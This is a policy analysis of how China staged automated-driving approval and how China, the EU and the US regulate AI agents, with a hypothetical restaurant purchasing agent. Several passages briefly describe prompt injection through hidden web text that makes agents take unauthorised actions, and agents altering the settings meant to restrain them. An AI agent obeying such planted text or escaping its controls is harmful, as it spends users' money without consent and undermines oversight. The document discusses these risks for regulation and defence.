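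The newest target, set in the industry plan that nine central agencies issued on 10 September 2026, is large-scale use of cars with automated driving by 2030. The plan also includes a goal of highly automated driving on motorways, urban expressways and some city roads, according to the *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* register. Cui reports a further goal for new-energy vehicles, mostly electric cars and plug-in hybrids, to make up 70% of new passenger car sales in China.

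The plan came out after every step in the table, so it can't have caused any of them, though the agencies had probably agreed on its priorities earlier. It will matter more for later steps. The binding safety standard takes effect only three and a half years before the end of 2030, and large-scale use will probably require sales to private owners well before then. The plan calls for revised laws on product access, traffic safety, road transport, mapping and insurance, so the agencies evidently don't expect to reach the target under the present rules.

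### Divided authority among ministries

No single Chinese ministry can approve an automated car for road use. Xue, Xu and Mullen (2020), in *Governance of Emerging Autonomous Driving Development in China*, found that legislation lagged and that the government relied mostly on lower-ranking documents, while companies explored the technology and pressed for policy.

Under this explanation, each ministry would first use the powers it already had, and anything that needed the legislature would come last. This is broadly what happened, as two drafts from 2021 show. The police ministry published a draft revision of the traffic law on 30 March, and the industry ministry published draft guidance on access for automated cars on 7 April. The industry ministry could proceed by issuing a notice with three other ministries, and had a pilot by November 2023. The traffic law had to go through the State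 Council and took more than five years to reach a first reading.

Article 5 of the new draft keeps authority divided. The police ministry remains in charge of traffic safety nationwide, while departments for industry, housing, transport, commerce, emergencies and market regulation each act within their own duties.

The United Nations' timetable explains the late safety standard better than divided authority does. The industry ministry led work on the standard and didn't need the legislature, yet drafting began only in 2025. China based its standard on the UN's global regulation and issued it five weeks after the UN forum adopted that text. Waiting meant that Chinese carmakers wouldn't have to design for different requirements at home and abroad.

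The ministries also cooperated more than rivalry alone would suggest. Three of them issued the testing rules together, four ran the pilot, and nine agencies signed the 2026 plan. Consultation took time, and in May 2020 alone the police and transport ministries sent 32 comments on the revised testing rules. But comments can improve a rule, so a slow process doesn't prove that the ministries were competing for authority.

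### Reaction to crashes

A government reacting to crashes would start work on new rules soon after a crash, and the rules would address what went wrong.

The Tongling crash of March 2025 changed how regulators treated driver assistance. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Beijing warned leading carmakers after the crash that it would enforce safety rules more tightly. The August 2025 draft notice on inattentive drivers may also have been a response, because the Xiaomi car in the crash had warned its driver to hold the wheel.

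But most of the steps toward Level 3 began before the Tongling crash. The testing rules and the pilot notice came years earlier, and the recorder project dates from 2021, according to 汽标委智能网联汽车分标委. The crash involved a Level 2 system, and the ministry still approved two Level 3 models less than nine months later. The crash may have delayed those permits or made their conditions stricter, but the dates can't show whether it did.

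An earlier death had much less effect. In January 2016, a Tesla driver died near Handan when the car hit a road sweeper, in what Yu and colleagues call China's first fatal crash involving Autopilot. The ministry didn't begin work on a mandatory Level 2 standard until 2024. The Tongling crash attracted far more public attention, and by then most new cars had driver assistance, so regulators had more reason to respond.

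### Intent and outcome

Officials put their intentions for some of the steps in writing. The ministries recorded how local reports shaped the revised testing rules. Yu and colleagues note that in 2021 a national transport plan encouraged cities to legislate first and build experience for national law. The ministries hoped the pilot would also build such experience, and Guo Shougang repeated that hope in September 2026, according to Cui.

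China issued permits before it had either the binding standard or the national law, but that doesn't mean anyone chose this order from the start. The drafts of the access rules and the traffic law came out eight days apart in spring 2021, which suggests that the ministries may have expected the two to advance together. The access rules then moved much faster. Once the permits were ready and the law wasn't, setting conditions on roads, speeds and users was a sensible way to go ahead.

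A mixture of causes explains the dates better than any single plan. Learning from local trials best explains the testing rules, and the 2025 target probably helped determine when the first permits came. The traffic law came last mainly because it had to go through the longest process.

The ministry's decision on sales to private buyers will be a better test of its priorities. If it allows them soon after July 2027, while the traffic law is still pending, the 2030 target will look like the stronger motive. If it first studies how ordinary owners respond to takeover requests and changes the conditions based on the results, the case that the staging was a deliberate experiment will be much stronger.

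## Current rules for AI agents in China, the European Union and the United States

An AI agent, unlike a chatbot, can act for a user without asking first. Suppose a user in Shanghai tells an assistant to book a hotel room in Hangzhou for next Friday, for at most 600 yuan. A chatbot would list some hotels. An agent would choose a room on a booking site, pay 580 yuan from the user's account and add the trip to their calendar. If it misread the date and the room was non-refundable, the user would lose the money before noticing the mistake.

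As of early December 2026, China, the European Union and the United States have no general licence for an AI agent. They regulate the model inside it, some of the work it does, and the payments and contracts it makes.

### Filing for generative AI services in China

China's interim measures on generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to an agent that a company builds only for its own staff. If a public service could influence opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this requirement applies to most general-purpose chatbots.

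The provider gives its provincial internet office details of its training data, blocked keywords and test results. Officials review and test the service before the national regulator completes the filing. Under the recommended standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

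These tests measure what a model writes. An assistant could pass all of them and still pay for a room on the wrong Friday.

A licence makes an activity lawful, whereas an ordinary filing only informs the authorities about it. China's filing for recommendation algorithms is close to an ordinary filing, because a company has ten working days after launch to submit its details. The filing for generative AI services is much closer to a licence, because officials examine the service before the public can use it.

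China's filing process for generative AI doesn't limit what users may do with a service afterwards, whereas conditional access for cars specifies the roads, speeds and users. A developer who builds an agent on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration, so the authorities may have tested the model long before anyone connected it to a bank account.

### The agent policy of May 2026

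On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, industry ministry and National Development and Reform Commission (the planning agency) issued the country's first policy on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) links the policy to the government's "AI plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy. The policy defines agents as intelligent systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously, according to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism.

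A full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* shows that the policy divides decisions into three classes:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

The policy doesn't assign specific decisions to the classes. For the hotel booking, comparing prices would probably belong in the third class and paying in the second. Changing the password on the user's bank account might belong in the first.

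It's less clear what counts as authorisation. The user who set a limit of 600 yuan may have authorised any suitable room, or may have expected to see the choice before paying. The policy gives users the right to know what an agent does by itself and the final say over it. For a refundable room, a notice afterwards and an easy way to cancel could be enough. For a non-refundable one, the final say means little unless the agent asks first. The policy doesn't make this distinction, but a developer could reasonably follow it.

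The policy's risk tiers depend on where an agent works and how much effect it could have, not on how autonomous it is. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the internet regulator and the sector's regulator decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

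The hotel assistant would probably fall in the lower tier, although it can spend the user's money. An agent that approves loans would almost certainly fall in the higher tier. But the policy doesn't list the sensitive sectors or set a threshold, such as a payment limit, above which an everyday assistant counts as sensitive.

It also doesn't specify what an agent must log or for how long, though it calls for research into blockchain and other ways of making an agent's behaviour traceable in important uses. It provides for pilots in industrial clusters, major industries and priority areas, but sets no conditions on the number of users or the size of transactions.

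The policy is a set of "implementation opinions", a low-ranking document like the notice behind the Level 3 pilot. It sets no penalties and gives no effective date. A regulator that wants to require approval for a medical or banking agent therefore has to rely on powers in another law.

The policy aims to promote AI agents as much as to control them. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". The policy names 19 areas of use, from factory scheduling to court paperwork, and supports a State Council target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. Officials plan to start with easier uses and proceed step by step.

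The same commentary reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of agents escaping control overstated, because people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. A spending cap works well for the hotel assistant, which can't lose more than the user has made available to it. The argument is weaker for an agent with wide access to its user's computer, because the agent may be able to read passwords or change the settings meant to restrain it.

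The government also controls who may own agent companies. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the office that reviews foreign investment blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on AI legislation, but China still had no dedicated AI law when the Supreme People's Court issued its opinion in September.

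### Digital identities, standards and pledges

When an agent contacts a hotel's booking system, the hotel may want to know who built the agent and whom it acts for. The May policy proposed registration platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare what they can do. In June 2026 China issued its first national standard on connecting agents, which includes a unified identity system (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). One aim of the standard is to get more businesses to use agents by cutting costs and improving security.

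An identity lets the hotel trace a booking to a particular agent. It doesn't prove that the user agreed to a non-refundable room, so the hotel or the payment company would need a separate record of the user's authorisation.

Industry associations have written standards that deal more directly with what agents do. The China Software Industry Association's *智能体行为安全要求* (2025) covers the security of agents' actions. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association drafted a method for grading agents' capabilities, *人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法* (2026). A high grade doesn't authorize an agent to act, so one that is very good at making payments may still need to ask before it makes one. Both documents are voluntary, but the May policy supports mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security.

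Baidu and other internet companies have also signed a pact on agents and personal data, which the China Internet Association released, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November 2026, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, led by a research academy under the industry ministry, launched a broader convention. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, including ways to verify agents, better security and protection for users, but also faster deployment in industry.

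The ministry could later turn these promises into standards through the academy. For now, a user who loses money can't sue a company merely for breaking a promise to its peers, though the pact might help show what a careful company would have done.

The companion rules of July 2026 are easy to confuse with the agent policy. They apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction, and require measures such as a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) notes that they exclude task-oriented uses such as customer service and work assistance. It also reports that the Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao apps had suspended their "AI agent features". Chinese apps use the same word, 智能体, for custom chat characters and for software that carries out tasks. Given the timing and subject of the rules, the apps had probably suspended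 the custom characters.

### Official action on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Depending on the access its user grants, it can read files, send emails, browse websites and run commands. It spread quickly in China in early 2026.

On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability platform warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw exposed users to attacks and data leaks. Further official advice in March was to give the agent as few permissions as possible, keep it off the open internet, and require human confirmation before it deleted files or sent data. Bloomberg reported the same month that the authorities had warned government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

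These warnings were not a national ban. While they were going out, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, proposed subsidies for developers and companies that used OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible if officials want businesses to experiment with agents, but not on machines that hold state or banking data.

Filing is poorly suited to software like this because it depends on a provider that offers a service to the public. Here, the user downloads the code, chooses a model and decides what the agent can access. The Chinese company behind the model may have completed its filing, but neither it nor the internet regulator has checked how the user set up the agent. The official advice therefore relies largely on users to protect themselves, unless an employer or a cloud company manages the installation.

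### The Supreme People's Court and agents

If the hotel assistant books the wrong Friday, the user may still have to pay the hotel. Under Article 48 of China's E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party that used the system. Legislators wrote the rule in 2018 with ordinary online ordering in mind, but it fits an agent reasonably well. The user's only recourse would then be to try to recover the 580 yuan from the assistant's provider.

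The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 has no special rule for such a claim. Under Article 3 of the opinion, someone who causes harm with AI is liable only if they were at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. According to the court's published text, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what else was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

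For the hotel booking, a court could ask whether the assistant showed the user the date before paying. A confirmation screen is an obvious safeguard and easy to add, so a provider that left it out would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care. If the user tapped "confirm" without reading the screen, their carelessness would count against them.

The court's official commentary says that more autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users, according to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. Autonomy should generally shift responsibility away from the user, because a user who doesn't see each step has less chance to prevent a mistake. But the user still has to show fault, and may not have access to a log of what the assistant did.

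Article 7 of the opinion mainly helps people whose reputation or privacy has been harmed by AI-generated content. They can notify the generative AI provider, which becomes liable if it doesn't act promptly. According to the court newspaper's account, the drafters compared this harm to ordinary infringement on the internet. Notice and removal work for a false statement that remains online, but they come too late to prevent a payment that an agent has already made.

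Cars and other physical AI products come under product liability instead of this fault rule. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, attributes this difference to the kind of harm involved. A car directly affects people's safety and property, while generative AI mainly produces digital information and doesn't directly cause physical injury. When deciding whether an AI product is defective, courts should consider its purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user had.

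Agents don't fit this division well. The hotel assistant is software, but it handles the user's money directly. An agent that sends commands to factory machinery could injure someone, even though its developer sold no machine. Courts could treat the machinery and its software as one product, but that is harder if a different company supplied the agent years later. Until courts decide such cases, the safer prediction is that the fault rule will apply to software agents.

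The opinion lets courts excuse someone who provides a code module free of charge and has disclosed its functions and security risks, according to the court newspaper's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). That might protect the developers of an open-source agent like OpenClaw. However, the rule appears in the part of the opinion on intellectual property, so it may not cover a claim by a user whose agent deleted their files. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, Fang Jianzhong (2026) criticises the opinion for leaving the test for fault and the limits of this exemption unclear.

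### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The EU's AI Act covers agents without defining them. Its definition of an AI system includes software that operates with some autonomy and produces decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The obligations depend mainly on what people use the system for.

The hotel assistant isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes choosing between job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. If an employer used the same agent to rank applicants, the agent would generally be high-risk. Its provider would have to manage risks, keep automatic logs and design the system so that a human could oversee and stop it. The employer would have to keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

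Even then, the provider wouldn't normally need a government licence. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system against the Act, declares that the system complies and registers it in an EU database. This is closer to American self-certification of cars than to EU type approval.

The EU regulates the model inside an agent separately. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them. A model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can classify other models this way. Its criteria include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, so a model could face stricter rules partly because it makes a capable agent.

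The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the standards that companies need for compliance were late. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
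| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An employer can therefore use a recruitment agent for another year before the Act's main safeguards apply to it, though data protection and discrimination law already do.

For the hotel assistant, European payment law matters more than the AI Act. A bank must normally ask the customer to confirm an online payment with two independent checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and must tie the confirmation to the amount and the recipient. An assistant in Paris could choose the room, but the user would often have to approve the payment in a banking app. Small payments and payments to recipients the customer has marked as trusted can be exempt. This rule predates modern agents, and it protects the user's right to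 make the final decision much more reliably than China's May policy does.

The check wouldn't necessarily catch the wrong Friday, because the banking app shows the price and the hotel but not the dates. The user also couldn't recover the money under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. The directive could help someone whose agent erased their family photographs, but a room booked for the wrong date is a purely financial loss, which the user would have to pursue under contract or consumer law.

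### Federal and state law in the United States

A company in the United States can release an agent without filing, registration or approval. Congress does not appear to have passed a general AI law as of early December 2026. Existing federal laws still apply, including those against deceptive advertising and unauthorised access to computers. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for agent security and identity, but its standards are voluntary.

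The federal government has tried to limit state regulation. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to follow state AI laws unless a court has blocked them.

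California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and all of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where loss of control over a model causes death or injury. New York has passed a similar law, effective 1 January 2027. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law on AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, but postponed it before it took effect. None of these laws would require a developer to get permission for the hotel assistant.

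Since January 2026, a second California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from answering a claim for damages by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable, because they can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an older contract law under which software can form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed the particular transaction. An American user whose agent booked a hotel for the wrong Friday would therefore probably owe the hotel, as a Chinese user would. Federal law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but it makes an exception when the consumer gave another person access to the account. It is uncertain whether an agent counts as such a person.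 If it does, consumers could bear losses that would otherwise fall on their banks.

A user's permission may not be enough to let an agent use a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 because Perplexity's browser agent shopped on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a US federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued, finding that users' consent probably didn't replace Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. If the courts accept Amazon's argument, large platforms will be able to decide which agents their customers may use on their sites. That could protect customers from unsafe agents, but it would also let a platform block a competitor's agent.

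### Utah's prescribing pilot

An agent may still need permission to do work that the law reserves for licensed people, such as prescribing medicine. Utah's AI law lets a state office relax particular state rules for a company during a supervised trial. In October 2026, the state used this approach for an AI that issues new acne prescriptions (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

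The AI comes from a company called Nolla Health and can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The physician's role shrinks in stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Nolla calls the pilot a US first. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician chose. For a new prescription, the AI must judge whether the patient has acne and which treatment is suitable.

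The first stage protects patients best, because the physician can stop a mistake before the patient gets the medicine. In the second stage, a patient may have used the wrong cream for days before the physician sees the decision. That delay is acceptable for mild skin treatments, whose harm is usually limited and reversible, but it would be much harder to justify for a drug that can cause serious harm with one dose.

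Even if the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 cases without one, it is about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. These bounds apply only to patients like those in the trial, and only while the software stays the same.

The value of the weekly check depends on how many cases the physician reviews. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week and makes a serious error in one case in 500. A physician who reviews 50 cases at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing an error. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 5%, that chance would rise to 92%.

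## Whether the driving model would carry over to AI agents

Utah let an AI prescribe acne treatments much as China let the first Level 3 cars onto the road. The task was narrow, a trained person was watching, and the person's role was to shrink as results came in. No Chinese authority appears to have put a software agent through stages like these. The argument that one will do so runs as follows:

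1. Chinese regulators staged driving automation. They allowed local trials, gave two models conditional access, then issued a binding safety standard, and left responsibility to a later law.
2. They did this because of what driving is like. A car works within set conditions, can record who was in control, has a known maker, already needed a licence, and visibly injures people when it fails.
3. AI agents share these features.
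4. Chinese regulators will therefore stage AI agents in the same way.

### What the history of driving supports

China staged the introduction of Level 3 and Level 4, but not Level 2. Carmakers had sold assisted driving to the public for years, and most new passenger cars had it, before any mandatory standard took effect. Meanwhile, the authorities relied mainly on the rule that the human is still the driver.

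Agents could follow the Level 2 path. A provider could call its agent an assistant, have the user tap "confirm" before each payment, and leave the user responsible for the result. This would also suit the State Council's 2027 target for agent adoption, which pilots on the scale of 49 cars couldn't meet.

The features of driving also explain only part of the order. A production target, the United Nations' timetable and a slow legislative process helped shape it, but won't recur in the same form for agents. Agencies' habit of using their existing powers is more likely to carry over, and the internet regulator already has the filing system for generative AI.

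Staging also requires the authorities to be able to hold a product back until they are ready. They could do that with Level 3 cars, which need approval and number plates. But phone assistants and cloud agents were already in large-scale use when the agent policy came out in May 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Officials could still hold back particular functions, such as paying without confirmation.

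### Which agents resemble cars

Agents differ so much that the claim about shared features is true of some and false of others:

| | Warehouse robot | Prescribing agent | Payment agent | General assistant | Agent the user downloads and runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded operating conditions | Yes, a known site | Yes, listed conditions and medicines | Yes, listed payees and sums | Mostly no | Only if the user sets them |
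| Record of who was in control | Yes, if the maker builds it in | Yes, in the medical record | Of the payment, less often of the decision | Partial | Only if the user keeps one |
| Identifiable maker | Yes | Yes | Often several companies | A provider, with other firms' tools | Developers with little control over use |
| Existing licence | Generally no | Yes | Yes, for the payment company | Filing only | No |
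| Visible physical harm | Yes | Yes, though sometimes delayed | No | Rarely | Rarely |

Engineers can specify a warehouse robot's operating conditions, such as its floor, loads and speed limit, before it starts work. This is harder for a general assistant, which may have to answer a landlord in the morning and sort tax files in the afternoon. Its provider can restrict its tools, but that doesn't limit the situations it encounters. An agent that can only read and send email can still send a confidential contract to the wrong person.

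Agents also face people who set out to deceive them, which is much rarer on the road. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes research in which attackers used prompt injection to make open-source agents take unauthorised actions. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. An attacker could place such text on a website the agent has permission to use, so staying within its operating conditions might not protect the agent.

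When an AI agent makes a payment, the bank keeps its own record that the agent's maker can't edit, which is an advantage over cars. But that record shows only that money moved, not whether the user wanted the purchase. Sun Haoliang counts the evidence rule against withholding records among the courts' tools for AI disputes, but the rule doesn't help if nobody kept a log, as may happen when an agent runs on the user's own computer.

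Carmakers buy parts from many suppliers, but one company applies for product access and is responsible for the whole car. An AI agent may combine one company's model, another's task-planning software, a third's shopping tool and a fourth's payment service. No general rule makes any of them responsible for the combination. The company whose name is on the app is the obvious one to hold responsible, since it selected the other parts.

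The driving rules are harder to apply to downloadable AI models, because developers can't recall the copies. In its opinion, the Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider how open and closed models differ in the control they allow. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University says the court exempted free open-source code partly because its providers can't control what others later do with it. The best reason for holding a carmaker responsible for violations is that it can correct every car, and that reason doesn't apply to a developer who can't correct the copies.

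Another difference is that suspending one faulty AI model could stop many companies' services. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) warns that many of an organisation's agents may depend on the same model and so share its weaknesses. Cars with the same software also share its weaknesses, but a regulator can suspend that software without stopping other makers' cars. If 50 companies had built agents on one faulty model, suspending it would stop all 50 services, including those that never used the faulty function.

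Whether a licence already exists is probably the best guide to what Chinese regulators will do, because a ministry acting by notice has to build on one. China's drug regulator already registers diagnostic software as a medical device, and the central bank licenses payment companies. Either regulator could start by allowing an agent to do a few named tasks. A general assistant has no comparable licence, only the filing of the generative AI service behind it. Robots lack one too, although they resemble cars in most other ways.

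A robot that crushes someone's hand will probably prompt an investigation. If a fault in an AI purchasing agent costs 100,000 people 30 yuan each, the total is 3 million yuan, but few of them will complain to the police. Pressure for strict rules may therefore build more slowly when a large loss is spread across many people.

The form of harm also affects liability, because the court treats automated cars and generative AI differently. Sun notes that even in medicine and finance, where higher risk raises the provider's duty of care, generative AI stays under the fault rule. A software agent that prescribes medicine could therefore go through the same kind of approval as an automated car without being subject to the same liability rules. Yablonskaya finds that the court's approach becomes stricter when AI has a physical body, so robots are the closest match to automated cars on liability.

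### A hypothetical purchasing agent

Suppose a company in Hangzhou offers an agent that orders food and cleaning supplies for small restaurants. The scheme below applies each step of the driving model to this agent, which suits the model fairly well. No Chinese authority appears to have proposed it.

**Local trial.** The city lets the company try the agent with 200 restaurants for 60 days. Each restaurant places five orders a day, and a company employee approves every payment. At 30 seconds per order, checking the 1,000 daily orders takes more than eight hours. Human approval is useful for a trial but soon becomes expensive as more restaurants join, since 10,000 restaurants would require about 50 such employees.

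The trial produces evidence much faster than road testing does. If the agent proposes no serious error in 60,000 orders, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is one in 20,000. At that rate, it could still propose two or three serious errors a day across 10,000 restaurants. The bound also applies only if later orders resemble those in the trial. They may not, because a dishonest supplier has much more reason to attack a service with 10,000 customers than one with 200.

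Under **capped permission**, the agent may then pay registered suppliers by itself, up to 500 yuan per order and 2,000 yuan per restaurant per day. These caps serve the same purpose as a speed limit. They protect each restaurant well but do less to limit the total loss across restaurants. If a faulty update made the agent spend every restaurant's full allowance, 10,000 restaurants could lose 20 million yuan in a day. Sending each update to 100 restaurants first would reduce the possible loss on the first day to 200,000 yuan.

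The mandatory log would have to record what the owner approved, what the agent read, when it asked for help, what it paid and which software version it used. It would need to include a copy of the supplier's web page, because without one an investigator couldn't tell a bad decision from a successful prompt injection. Similarly, an investigator can't tell from a car's list of detected objects that the system mistook a lorry for a sign. The payment company could hold a copy of the log so that the agent's provider couldn't alter the only one.

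Regulators could set a binding standard that requires the agent to buy at least as carefully as an attentive human buyer, who checks the quantity, delivery date, supplier and total price. The drafting note to Shanghai's voluntary standard on agents' capabilities, *《人工智能 智能体能力分级与评测方法》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2026), says that evaluating an agent, unlike evaluating a model, requires real business situations. Testers should check that the agent achieves the business goal and follows the rules while doing so. For the restaurant agent, they could build simulated shops, some with hidden instructions, and see what it buys.

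The benchmark is less exact for AI agents than for driving, because attentive buyers may disagree about whether frozen prawns are an acceptable substitute for fresh ones, while attentive drivers agree that a car should avoid a cyclist.

**Provider responsibility.** If the agent makes a payment that the owner didn't authorise, the provider refunds it and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the model's developer. This copies the Level 3 pilot, where the company using the cars pays first. Article 97 of the draft traffic law is harder to copy because it deals with breaches of traffic rules that already apply to human drivers. Ordering ten times too many prawns breaks no existing rule, so regulators would have to define violations for agents before they could penalise anyone for them.

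The scheme works because the task is narrow, one company provides the service, and every payment goes through a licensed firm. If the provider also let the agent negotiate contracts and arrange staff shifts, a cap of 500 yuan per order would be a poor measure of the harm it could do.

### When the user approves a plan

A car's recorder can log when the system handed control to the driver. A purchase made through an AI agent has no such moment, because the user may set the goal while the agent chooses how to reach it.

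Suppose the restaurant's owner approves a plan to buy food for a party of 30 on Saturday for at most 1,800 yuan. The owner returns to the kitchen, and the agent makes nine payments over three hours. All nine are within the caps, including these:

| Payment | What the owner approved | Who should bear the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 yuan for fresh prawns | The plan listed them | The owner, even if the guests don't eat them |
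| 450 yuan for frozen prawns after a second supplier ran out of fresh ones | The plan didn't mention substitutes | Unclear |
| 300 yuan for "priority delivery", because of hidden text on a supplier's page | Nothing of the kind | The provider first, which can then pursue the supplier |

A record that "the user approved the plan" and "the agent made the payment" is accurate but doesn't settle the dispute over the frozen prawns. It is more useful to ask how much choice the owner had given the agent. If the owner selected "allow substitutes" on the approval screen, the owner accepted that risk. If the option was hidden in the agent's settings, the provider should bear more of the loss.

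*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) matches Level 3 driving with agents for which a human "selects plan, oversees execution". The owner selected the plan but did not oversee its execution. A Level 3 user must be ready to respond within seconds, whereas the owner might not look at a message until lunch service ends.

The delay is usually less dangerous than in a car because an agent can stop and wait, which is its equivalent of a minimal-risk manoeuvre. But if the agent cancels the old order and then pauses before placing the new one, the restaurant may have no food on Saturday. A standard could require the agent to secure the replacement before it cancels anything.

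Asking the owner to confirm all nine payments would give a clearer record but might not give the owner more control, because someone busy in a kitchen will probably tap "yes" nine times without reading. It would be better to ask only about departures from the plan, such as a substitute, a new charge or a nonrefundable payment.

Chinese work on driving suggests how to divide the duties. Guo Xuanchen of Zhejiang University, in *自动驾驶汽车法律规制中“驾驶人”概念的重塑* (2025), explains that applying traffic law means first identifying the driver and then determining whether that person breached a duty. Automation makes it difficult to identify the driver. Guo would keep the concept of a driver but divide it into human and organisational drivers. A human driver would have to stay fit to take over and do so when necessary, while an organisation acting as driver would have to keep the automated system working properly.

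Guo's article is about cars, but its division of duties would also suit the restaurant. The owner would have to answer reasonable requests, and the provider would have to keep the agent within the plan. Both could breach their duties over the same payment, so a court wouldn't have to decide which of them was "in control". Chinese legal scholars seem to have published little that directly compares agents with cars. The court's distinction between automated cars and generative AI counts against carrying over the liability rules, but it doesn't rule out staged permission.

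### Proposals for levels, identities and authorisation

Several researchers have tried to define levels for AI agents similar to those for driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale directly. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system with restricted autonomy on their scale can do one automated task, one with partial autonomy can do a range of them, and one with full autonomy can do every task without oversight.

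The adapted scale combines how many things an agent can do with how independently it does them. The driving taxonomy separates the two at most levels, so a shuttle that serves only one park can still be Level 4. On the adapted scale, an agent that only buys prawns but never asks permission could rank below an assistant that does many tasks and asks before each one.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by defining five levels according to the user's role, from operator to observer. At the third level, the agent leads but consults the user for their preferences and expertise. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a provider could make a very capable agent ask for approval. This is close to how a carmaker declares a level, and it has the same weakness, because a provider could declare that the user is in charge but design an approval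 screen that nobody reads.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts those five levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. It cites driving as proof that regulation can be based on such a scale. China's experience only partly supports this. Its driving automation taxonomy took effect in 2022, but the bill that would give the categories force in traffic law was still pending in late 2026.

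*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, draws lessons about liability for AI agents from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves and generally protects the car's user from prosecution for the driving. Applying it to agents would require a company to accept similar responsibility before an agent's release. This is realistic for the Hangzhou provider but not for an anonymous developer who posts code online.

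China's May 2026 policy sorts agents by sector and potential impact, so a bank's agent that recommends a loan and one that approves it could be in the same tier. Adding levels of autonomy would separate them and let a regulator reduce human checks one step at a time.

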